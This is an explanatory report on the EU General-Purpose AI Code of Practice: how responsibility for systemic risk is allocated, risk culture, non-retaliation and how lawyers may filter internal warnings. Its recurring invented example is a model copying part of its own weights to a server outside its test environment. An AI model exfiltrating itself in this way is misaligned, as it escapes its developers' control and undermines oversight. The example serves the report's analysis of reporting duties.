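# Risk culture, staff concerns and serious incident reporting in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

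## How the Code relates to the AI Act, and what legal filtering means

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can handle a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. It is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that develop the most advanced ones. From here on, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter, except where the whole document is being discussed.

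Two of its ten commitments concern how information about risk travels inside a company. Under Commitment 8, a company defines who is responsible for managing risk at each level, gives those people adequate resources and promotes a "healthy risk culture". Under Commitment 9, it tracks serious incidents (broadly, events in which a model leads to grave harm) and reports them to the authorities. Both commitments depend on engineers and researchers noticing problems and telling colleagues, usually in writing. Company lawyers have reasons to be wary of written warnings, because a warning can trigger a duty to report, and a court or regulator may later read it as proof that the company knew about the problem.

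### Which models and companies the duties cover

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers gives a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models mainly have to produce documents: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

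Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The market effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

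*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out two ways for a model to enter this category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb above. The second is for the Commission to designate a model below that threshold because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Open-source models are not exempt.

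The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall into the category. They wrote this in a statement that accompanies the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. They also warned that the threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models, since some estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

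*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, briefly sets out four further duties for providers in this category. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, whether or not a provider has signed the Code. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

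### What a signature is worth

Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk but does not specify how much mitigation is enough or who in the company should decide. Codes of practice exist to fill that gap. Under *Article 56*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of these codes. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry and academics can support the work. A provider may then rely on a code to show that it complies with Article 55.

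Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but its opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition; Zacherl, 2025). A signatory could keep every commitment and still, in principle, be in breach of the Act. The Act also provides for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one of these gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not, meaning that authorities start by assuming the provider complies on the points the standard covers.

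The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026). A recital gives the reason: codes have "limited legal effect", so there is no strict need for formal approval (Council of the EU, 2026). The Commission could still set binding common rules if the AI Office found a code inadequate, but the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have already found this one adequate. The Code is therefore soft law, meaning published rules that companies agree to follow but that are not themselves legally binding.

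Signing still has practical advantages. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) undertakes to concentrate on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it promises them "increased trust". A provider that stays outside has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. This matters more than it may seem. Even a company that has refused to sign may end up explaining, measure by measure, where its practice departs from the Code, and that would include its arrangements for risk culture and incident reporting. (The guidelines do not bind anyone either. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.)

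According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing, a provider may withdraw its signature at any time. It may also opt out of a chapter, but it can then no longer use the Code to demonstrate compliance on that subject. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, and an updated text needs new signatures.

### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026, the Commission's official list included 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

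Meta is notably absent from the first group of signatories, which Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). It had already announced that it would not sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either, though their absence does not mean they publicly refused.

The list is less informative about smaller companies. A provider without a systemic-risk model can limit itself to the transparency and copyright chapters, or voluntarily take on the safety chapter for models it specifies. The list does not show which of these providers have taken on the safety chapter, so a small company's presence on it does not prove that the company has accepted Commitments 8 and 9.

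### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can request documents and information from a provider (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it for that purpose (Article 92), and require measures ranging from mitigating a risk to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model (Article 93). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", a continuing exchange with the provider about its practices, and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

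They are backed by fines. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could therefore be fined up to EUR 300 million. For a company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, the maximum is EUR 15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give the provider a hearing. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

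The Commission cannot fine a company solely for breaking the Code. Article 101 allows fines on four grounds: infringing the Act itself, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has required, and refusing access for an evaluation. However, a signatory that relied on the Code to demonstrate compliance and then breaks a commitment must demonstrate compliance another way. The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must take account of commitments "made" in a code, but the guidelines refer to commitments "implemented" in line with it, which suggests that signing the Code without following it will do little to reduce a fine.

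Of the two commitments about internal information, only incident reporting (Commitment 9) has a counterpart in Article 55, so a signatory that ignores it is probably infringing the Act as well. None of the article's four duties mentions risk culture or the treatment of staff who raise concerns. To fine a provider for a workplace in which people are afraid to speak, the Commission would have to argue that the fear led to a failure in something Article 55 does require, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risk. That argument is possible but harder to make, and the provider could answer that it manages risk well by other means.

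The AI Office is also limited in what it can find out. The Digital Omnibus lets its officials enter business premises, examine records and ask staff for explanations on the spot, but under the Council of the EU's text, these powers apply to its supervision of AI systems, such as a product that a provider builds on its own model. The Commission's lists of its powers over models, and so over the Article 55 duties, do not include such inspections. For those duties, the AI Office depends largely on testing the model and on what the company hands over.

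### Legal filtering

The records a company hands over depend on what its staff wrote and what happened to the text afterwards. In an invented example, an engineer at a provider writes to the safety team: "In last night's test the model copied part of its own weights to a server outside the test environment. The version our customers use has the same permissions. I think we should suspend it until we know why." (The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained model.) A company lawyer reads the message before it goes any further and proposes replacing it with: "During testing, the team observed an unexpected file transfer. A review of the configuration is under way."

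Even if every word of the new version is true, the managers who receive it do not learn that the file was part of the model, that customers are using a version that could do the same, or that the engineer advised suspending it. The change could also affect the company's legal position. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts a model's exfiltration of its own parameters among the serious cybersecurity breaches that fall under the incident duty. Anyone who read the first message would have to ask whether that duty applied, but someone who read only the second would have no reason to ask.

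This is legal filtering, which means screening, rewording, delaying or suppressing internal reports because of their possible legal consequences. Neither the Act nor the Code uses the term. An internal report here is any concern or observation about a risk that a member of staff passes on inside the company, even in a chat message. The lawyer might filter without rewriting anything, by holding the engineer's message for three weeks or asking her to telephone next time instead. After one such experience, she may leave out the awkward sentence herself.

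Lawyers also have good reasons to change a report. If the logs show that the file held test data rather than weights, the engineer's message is false, and correcting it helps everyone. A lawyer can also have good reason to strike out "we have broken the AI Act", which the engineer is in no position to know, to remove a customer's name, or to tell the company that it does have to report. These changes don't make the risk harder to see, whereas filtering does, out of concern for the company's legal exposure.

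It is not always easy to tell a correction from filtering. If a lawyer changes "this will happen to customers" to "this could happen to customers", the edit may be either, depending on what the test established. Judging it requires the original message and the reason for the change, which a company worried about evidence least wants to keep.

Article 101 is a weak remedy for the same reason. The Commission can fine a provider that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But if the engineer's warning disappeared before anyone saved it, the company can hand over its entire file in good faith without including the warning. The power to demand documents may even give cautious lawyers another reason to keep warnings out of them. The Code's drafters saw part of the difficulty, and in a recital the signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an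 admission of wrongdoing". That may reassure a company about the report it sends to the AI Office, but not about how a court will treat the emails that preceded it.

The Code nevertheless includes commitments that work against filtering: clear responsibility for risk, a culture of speaking openly, no retaliation against those who do, and records made before anything goes wrong. Companies accept these commitments voluntarily, and the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking them. Can they still keep a warning intact until it reaches the people who have to act on it?

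## Who must answer for systemic risk inside the company

A warning can only reach the right people if the company has decided who they are. The three measures under Commitment 8 cover this decision (Measure 8.1), the resources these people need (Measure 8.2) and risk culture (Measure 8.3).

### Four responsibilities and five levels

Measure 8.1, in the text the European Commission published, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to a serious incident. Support and monitoring means helping the people who own the risks and checking how they manage them. Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's arrangements are adequate. A company may add to these responsibilities but may not drop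 any of them.

The signatory then allocates these responsibilities across five levels, in whatever way suits its structure. The first is the "management body in its supervisory function", which for most companies means the board, though an independent council can take its place. The second is the management body "in its executive function", meaning the top executives, and the third is the operational teams. The fourth and fifth are internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, and external ones, such as third-party auditors. Both are included only "if available", so the basic wording of Measure 8.1 does not oblige a company to have either.

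The glossary defines "management body" as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, that both runs the company and supervises the people running it, and that may split those functions between separate parts. This definition fits a German company, which has separate management and supervisory boards, better than a Californian one, where the head of research usually doesn't sit on any board. But Measure 8.1 gives "Head of Research" as an example of a member of the management body, so the drafters presumably meant to include senior executives in general, though the definition doesn't explicitly include them.

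### What is enough to satisfy Measure 8.1

Companies could combine the responsibilities and levels in many ways, but a signatory is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it meets the following four conditions, as appropriate for the risks of its models. Three of the conditions are lighter for small and medium-sized enterprises and the slightly larger "small mid-caps".

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Lighter version for smaller companies |
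|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one member of the board |
| Ownership | Top executives who also run the business that may create the risk, such as the head of research or of product, with operational managers under them | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one top executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk | At least one top executive, with no express ban on also running such business |
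| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, with the support of an internal audit function or equivalent, and of external assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the arrangements itself, for example by approving the company's assessment of its Framework |

The ownership condition makes people who can act on the risk responsible for it. A head of research decides how the company trains and tests its models, and under this arrangement cannot deny responsibility for safety to the board. But the same person also has a launch date to meet and will look bad if a model has to be withdrawn from the market. The presumption therefore requires another executive, with no such stake, to monitor how the owners handle the risk.

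The lighter version removes much of this protection. In a small company, the same executive could apparently run research and monitor its risks. The lighter version is meant to spare small companies a bureaucracy they cannot staff, which is reasonable, but a model is not less dangerous because fewer people built it. The qualification "as appropriate for the systemic risks" leaves the AI Office some room to expect more from a small company with a very capable model.

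A company that meets all four conditions is presumed to satisfy Measure 8.1. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Code cannot discharge a duty under the Act, so the presumption covers only that Measure. A company organised differently may still satisfy the Measure, but it will have to make that case itself.

Commitment 8 has one link to the binding duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Code's glossary counts "governance mitigations", which come from Commitments 7 to 10, as systemic risk mitigations alongside safety and security measures. The Commission could therefore argue that a company has left out part of the mitigation if nobody there answers for a risk. The glossary of a voluntary code does not determine what the Act means, but a signatory that has relied on the Code would find it awkward to contest this argument.

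### What the company has to write down

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, to describe how the company allocates responsibility. The signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework, so the AI Office can see whether the company has a risk executive and what else that person runs.

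It is less clear whether the Framework must also describe how information reaches these people. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes sections on responsibilities, resources, risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. But in its notes, METR interprets the general requirement to describe risk assessment and mitigation as covering only Commitments 2 to 6. On that reading, a company must say who holds each responsibility, because Measure 1.1 lists this separately, but could leave out how warnings reach them. The glossary supports a broader reading because it counts governance among the mitigations. Even then, the Framework needs only a "high-level description", which may be a sentence or two.

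At least once a year after placing a model on the market, the signatory must also assess whether it has followed its Framework and whether the Framework is adequate. The assessment must cover any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. The Framework's level of detail therefore matters, because failing to follow a reporting route counts as a departure only if the Framework describes that route.

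### The three lines model

Many companies outside AI already divide responsibility for risk in a similar way, using the three lines model. The best-known version is published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The first line is the people who run the business and own its risks. The second is specialists, such as risk managers, who support and check them. The third is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of how well the other two are doing. These lines correspond to what the Code calls ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, with the board's oversight above them.

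Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed the model for AI companies well before the Code existed. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) starts from the problem that it is often unclear who in such a company is responsible for managing AI risk. Schuett argues that the model could reveal and close gaps in risk coverage, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee management. The first benefit is relevant to legal filtering, because a risk specialist or an auditor may still come across a warning that a manager withholds. But this only works if they have their own sources and don't all rely on the same edited summary.

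*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the case for the third line in particular. Internal auditors are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, so they can tell it about problems the chief executive would rather it did not hear about. Schuett also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The last point may be a serious obstacle in an AI company, because an auditor trained in accounting could read the log of a model copying its own weights and mistake it for an ordinary file transfer.

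Measure 8.1 specifies what the risk executive may not run, but not who appoints the risk executive or the head of internal audit, who sets their pay or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive does all three, the separation from research and product may do little to make them independent.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which sets out criteria for grading companies' safety frameworks, includes a similar separation. Its executive risk officer makes sure that the risk management process runs properly but does not own the risks. Its board committee has a broader role than the one in Measure 8.1, because it oversees all decisions involving risk. The Measure 8.1 committee only has to oversee "processes and measures", which it could do conscientiously for years by reviewing procedures and reading quarterly summaries, without ever seeing an engineer's warning.

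### The means to do the work

Measure 8.2 requires the signatory to ensure that its management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks of the company's models and include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

Computing power is an unusual item in a rule about corporate governance, but a risk executive may need it to check the research team's work. Suppose the executive doubts the team's explanation of a worrying test result. The obvious next step is to run the test again, which can require a lot of expensive hardware for a large model. If the head of research controls all that hardware, the executive has to ask the person under scrutiny for permission to rerun the test.

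Access to information matters most for legal filtering, where lawyers edit warnings before executives see them. An executive whose staff can read the test logs and the safety team's messages does not depend on anyone's summary, while one who receives a monthly report from the research department after lawyers have reviewed it has very limited access to information. The Code does not say which kind of access it means. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and it is hard to see how a reworded warning could meet that test when the original was available.

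### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise when they implement it. Its institutional author is the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the ground that providers most need clarification there, and covers resources and risk culture in less depth.

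The study uses the three usual methods of legal interpretation: literal (the ordinary meaning of the words), systematic (the surrounding text and related law) and teleological (the purpose of the rule). It also draws on general principles of EU law, especially proportionality, under which a rule should not demand more than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that gives a rule practical effect. It then relates the three measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 only.

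Under the most convincing reading of the Code, which is fairly clear but not certain, a company's lawyers may comment on a warning but may not withhold it from the risk executive. The literal wording of Measure 8.1 does not forbid legal filtering. The surrounding text points against it, because Measure 8.2 requires access to information, and in a recital the signatories recognise that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before they become aware of it. The purpose of the measure also points against filtering, since an executive who sees only what the lawyers let through cannot monitor much. But proportionality counts against banning legal review altogether, because the company can send the executive the original message along with the lawyer's comments.

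Neither the Code nor the Act states that rule, and the AI Office or a court could disagree with it. The study does not bind providers. A recital says the Code is to be read in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, but it is doubtful whether a study counts as guidance. Its checklist may still matter in practice, because a company that ignores advice from the Commission's own department can expect to be asked why.

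### The route of one warning

In the earlier example, an engineer reported that a model had copied part of its own weights to an outside server, and she recommended suspending the version that customers use. Here, we assume that her company meets all four conditions for the presumption.

If she tells her manager, the warning enters the chain of ownership. The manager can stop the test but probably cannot cut off customers, so the warning has to reach the head of research and the head of product. They can suspend the model, and Measure 4.2 may require them to, since the company may keep offering a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. But everyone along this route has a reason to hope that the problem is small, so they could soften the warning before a lawyer sees it.

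In the example, however, she wrote to the safety team. If that team works for the risk executive, her message is already outside the research and product management chain, and the executive can read it in her own words. This is the earliest point at which an independent person could receive the warning without it passing through the legal department. It also fits the executive's role, because the presumption assigns risk assessments to the risk executive, who therefore routinely needs test results. But Measure 8.1 does not specify where the safety team must sit. If it belongs to the research department, the executive may learn of the message only when the head of research forwards it or someone on the executive's staff looks at the logs.

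Internal audit is another way round the lawyers, but a slower one. Auditors usually examine whether arrangements work after the fact, so they are unlikely to get a model suspended the next morning. But they are well placed to discover filtering. An auditor could pick 20 alarming test results from the past quarter and compare what staff wrote about each one at the time with what reached the risk executive and the board committee. If "copied part of its own weights" had become "an unexpected file transfer", the comparison would show it, provided somebody had kept the original. An outside auditor with the same access could do this too.

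The risk executive has no stated right to take a warning directly to the board committee. Measure 8.1 gives an express line to the board only to those who provide assurance, and they report on whether the company's processes are adequate. A sensible company would grant the executive direct access, but another could require the executive to go through the chief executive and still meet all four conditions.

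Measure 8.1 gives the legal department no role in these steps, so the Code does not require a lawyer to approve a warning before it is passed on. But the Measure does not restrict legal review either, so a company can add it at any point, such as before the engineer's message leaves her team or before the committee's papers go out.

A company could even make its general counsel, the head of the legal department, the risk executive. The presumption excludes only people who run core business that may create systemic risk, and a general counsel normally runs neither research nor product development. The one executive meant to receive warnings independently would then also be in charge of limiting the company's legal exposure. The AI Office could object that this arrangement is not "appropriate" for the risks, but it could not cite a rule that forbids it.

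A company can rule this out in its own Framework. It could require that the original of every warning about systemic risk go to the risk executive at the same time as to any lawyer, and allow the risk executive to take it to the board committee. If a lawyer then held back the engineer's message, the company would have to record this departure from the Framework, with the reason, in its next assessment.

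## Healthy risk culture and protection for staff who raise concerns

The engineer in the example wrote her warning down, but she might not have. If she expects to lose a promotion over it, or if her earlier warnings came back reworded and changed nothing, she may keep the next one to herself, and even a good reporting route won't help. Measure 8.3 addresses this by having companies promote a healthy risk culture. Risk culture means the shared habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk.

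### One obligation and seven examples

Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, as published by the European Commission, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take "appropriate measures" to ensure that people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1 "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The Code uses "will" for obligations, so signatories must do both.

The duty to promote a healthy risk culture applies to the whole company, including the engineer. The duty to ensure a reasoned and balanced approach applies only to people with assigned responsibilities, such as the head of research or the risk executive, but it is firmer because the company has to aim at a particular result. It also gives some ground for objecting to legal filtering, because a head of research who has read only about "an unexpected file transfer" cannot take a reasoned approach to the possibility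 that a model is copying its own weights.

The list contains seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, with "and/or" before the last one. An indicator is an observable sign of something that can't be observed directly. Apart from staff surveys, the Code specifies hardly any evidence for these indicators. The table gives plausible evidence for each one and a reason to be careful with that evidence.

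| Indicator | Evidence that would show it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly communicating the Framework to staff | Staff meetings about the Framework; a launch that executives postponed because of it | Speeches are cheap |
| The company allows clear communication and challenge of decisions about systemic risk | Minutes that record objections and the answers to them | Whoever writes the minutes can leave an objection out |
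| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | Bonus rules; who sets the pay of the people who test models | A large bonus for launching on time can outweigh everything else |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the Framework | The questions, response rates and results by team over several years | The most frightened people may not answer |
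| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | A log with each report's original text, the decision and the reason for it | Few reports can mean few problems or a lot of fear |
| The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy on the company's website; dated notices to staff | Staff may know the policy and not trust it |
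| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose information about systemic risk outside it | What happened to the careers of people who spoke out; lawsuits and settlements | There may be no known cases because nobody has dared |

The indicators on clear communication and on internal reports are the most useful against legal filtering. If a lawyer changes "copied part of its own weights" to "an unexpected file transfer", the company has hardly allowed clear communication. It would also struggle to show that it acted "appropriately" on the engineer's report. Under the glossary, an appropriate action must be suitable and necessary, and reviewing a server's configuration is not a suitable response to a model that copies itself.

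Surveys are much worse at detecting when warnings are filtered. Staff who don't know what happens to their reports can honestly say they feel comfortable raising concerns, so a company that filters every warning could still get excellent results. A better test would be to show the engineer the version of her warning that reached the risk executive and ask whether it still contains what she wanted to say.

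### The wording on retaliation

The non-retaliation indicator is by far the most detailed of the seven. It covers "any person" who acquired the information through work for the company. That includes current and former employees, contractors, interns and probably the outside testers it hires, but not a customer who discovers the same danger.

The company must not retaliate "in any form", directly or indirectly. The examples are termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and creating a hostile work environment. This list follows the word "including", and under the glossary any such list is a minimum. Withholding a bonus or moving an engineer to an unwanted project would therefore also count as retaliation.

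The mention of legal action matters because employment contracts often include clauses that restrict what staff may disclose. Suing a former employee under such a clause would count as retaliation if she had disclosed a systemic risk in one of the ways the indicator covers. The clause itself is harder to call retaliation, since she signed it before she had anything to disclose, but it may keep her quiet just as effectively. The indicator also does not specify who has to prove why the company acted. This matters because if the engineer's next evaluation is poor, her manager will probably say that it reflects her work.

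The information must be about systemic risks from the company's models. It need not reveal a breach of the law, so it can cover dangerous model behaviour that no rule prohibits. Information that a model has copied its own weights should qualify, because loss of control is one of the four systemic risks the Code requires signatories to consider, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A complaint that the company misdescribed its training data for copyright purposes probably would not qualify.

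The person must also have "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity", meaning that the information is true, but she does not have to be right. If the logs showed a file with the name and size of the model's weights, the engineer had reasonable grounds for her warning even if the file later turned out to hold test data. A rumour heard over lunch would probably not have been enough. Her motives are irrelevant. If legal filtering leaves only "an unexpected file transfer" in the company's records, she will find it harder to show that her belief was reasonable.

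The hardest phrase to interpret is "publishing or providing" information "to competent authorities". If "to competent authorities" applies only to "providing", the indicator also protects someone who publishes the information, for example by giving it to a newspaper. If it applies to both verbs, the indicator protects only people who approach an authority. The first reading is more convincing, because nobody publishes something to a regulator. The previous draft also already covered people who provided information to authorities, so adding "publishing" would change nothing under the second reading. A company could reply that such a broad freedom to go public, without trying any other route first, would need clearer wording.

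"Competent authorities" should include the AI Office, although the indicator does not name it. It would be absurd to protect someone who reports a systemic risk to any authority except the one that supervises systemic risk. Still, the Code elsewhere refers to the AI Office "and, as applicable," to national competent authorities, which could be read to mean that the AI Office is not itself a competent authority.

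Neither reading of the phrase covers the engineer. She wrote to the safety team, and telling colleagues is neither publishing nor informing an authority. The Code's most detailed protection therefore begins only when a warning leaves the company, whereas legal filtering affects warnings that stay inside. If her manager punished her for the message, the company would have a problem with other indicators, such as staff being comfortable raising concerns, but not with this one. (EU whistleblower law also protects some internal reports, and the Code leaves that law untouched.)

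Filtering a warning isn't retaliation either. A lawyer who rewrites the engineer's message does not demote her, sue her or make her life unpleasant, so a company could reword every warning its staff write without retaliating against anyone.

### How non-retaliation lost its own commitment

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024. Under Measure 19, signatories would set up whistleblowing channels, give "appropriate whistleblowing protections" and tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed. The legal basis was Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The draft's governance measures did not mention risk culture.

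In the EU AI Office's feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), participants could rate each measure on a scale from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". Participants were also asked whether further whistleblowing measures might help with assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The survey on this draft received 354 responses.

The whistleblowing provisions then grew considerably in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024. Commitment 18 called for companies with more than 50 employees to set up the channels and protections that the Directive requires, and it listed the main ones. It only encouraged smaller companies to do something similar. The draft also suggested six performance indicators. Under these, a company would offer anonymous channels specifically for concerns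 about systemic-risk models, record the AI-related reports it received by type, and document how long it took to respond and to act. A separate measure required companies to keep evidence of their whistleblower policies.

With such records, the AI Office could have seen, for example, when a report about a model copying its weights came in and that nobody acted on it for three weeks. The second draft was also the first to mention a healthy risk culture, though it only "encouraged" signatories to promote one.

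The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 11 March, more or less reversed this balance. It made promoting a healthy risk culture an obligation and gave five example signs of one. It reduced whistleblowing to a single sentence, Commitment II.13, headed "Non-retaliation protections". Signatories would not retaliate against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or, as appropriate, to national authorities, and would tell workers once a year about the AI Office's mailbox, if it existed. Only this draft made non-retaliation a commitment of its own. In the previous two, it was part of a broader commitment on whistleblowing.

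The drafters explained that some stakeholders feared a summary of the Directive might diverge from it and create legal ambiguity, while several small companies and civil society organisations wanted the Code to refer to it. The drafters kept a reference but moved it to a proposed recital. Because stakeholders were also concerned that the Directive did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees, the drafters derived a "modest" non-retaliation requirement from Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They also removed the performance indicators throughout the Code. Some stakeholders had found the commitment on responsibility too prescriptive, partly because they thought its indicators were compulsory, which the drafters had not intended.

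The final text of July 2025 reduced the 16 safety and security commitments to ten and dropped Commitment II.13. Non-retaliation became the last example in Measure 8.3. The new wording was broader because it covered "any person" rather than any worker, mentioned publishing and gave examples of retaliation. But it was no longer a promise that every signatory made. An annual notice about the company's own policy replaced the one about the AI Office's mailbox.

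Two smaller changes also matter for legal filtering. The final text drops the third draft's example of a good incentive, which was rewards for "internal flagging of systemic risks". The third draft also warned against people in charge being "risk-ignorant", which is what filtering makes them. The final text instead asks for a "reasoned" approach. That arguably covers the same point, since nobody can reason about a risk they have not heard of, but the new wording makes the point easier for a company to dispute.

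### Why it became an indicator

The chairs did not explain the change in the statement they published with the final text. The reason may be partly editorial, since the drafters wanted a shorter Code and non-retaliation fits under risk culture. Industry had also complained for months that the Code went further than the Act. A commitment on the treatment of staff was vulnerable to that complaint because it rested on an article that does not mention staff.

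The industry criticism, however, was more general. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, a lobby group for internet companies, told Euronews (2025) that the third draft still contained provisions that went beyond the Act, such as external risk assessments. Project DISCO, a policy blog of the technology industry association CCIA, argued that such provisions would put signatories at a disadvantage compared with companies that did not sign. This is a serious objection to a voluntary code, because fewer companies will sign if the burdens outweigh the benefits.

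Two industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register make similar points. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* describes many of the systemic-risk commitments as overly prescriptive or duplicative and warns that redundant paperwork would divert resources from safety work. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asks the drafters to merge overlapping commitments and drop the requirement to report near misses. Neither paper mentions whistleblowing, non-retaliation or risk culture. Pressure for a shorter Code that stayed closer to the Act may well be why non-retaliation no longer has its own commitment, but these papers do not show that companies asked for this change.

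The human rights organisation WITNESS had the opposite complaint about the Code as a whole. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it called the final text more balanced than the drafts but remained concerned that private-sector interests had taken priority over civil society's requests on fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that providers had obtained "important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code" (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

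The chairs apparently did not think Measure 8.3 had solved the problem. In their statement on the final text, they named whistleblower protection as an example of a remaining legal gap and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel.

### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office will learn little about a company's culture from its Framework, because the company may be able to leave culture out, as it may with reporting routes. A Framework could be complete and name the risk executive without mentioning whether staff are afraid to talk to that person.

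Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep a record of how they assess and mitigate systemic risk, including their main decisions, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they follow the Code. The Code's glossary includes governance among the mitigations, so the record should cover whatever a company does to promote a healthy risk culture. The AI Office could therefore request the questions and results of a staff survey, the bonus rules for people who test models, or the log of internal reports.

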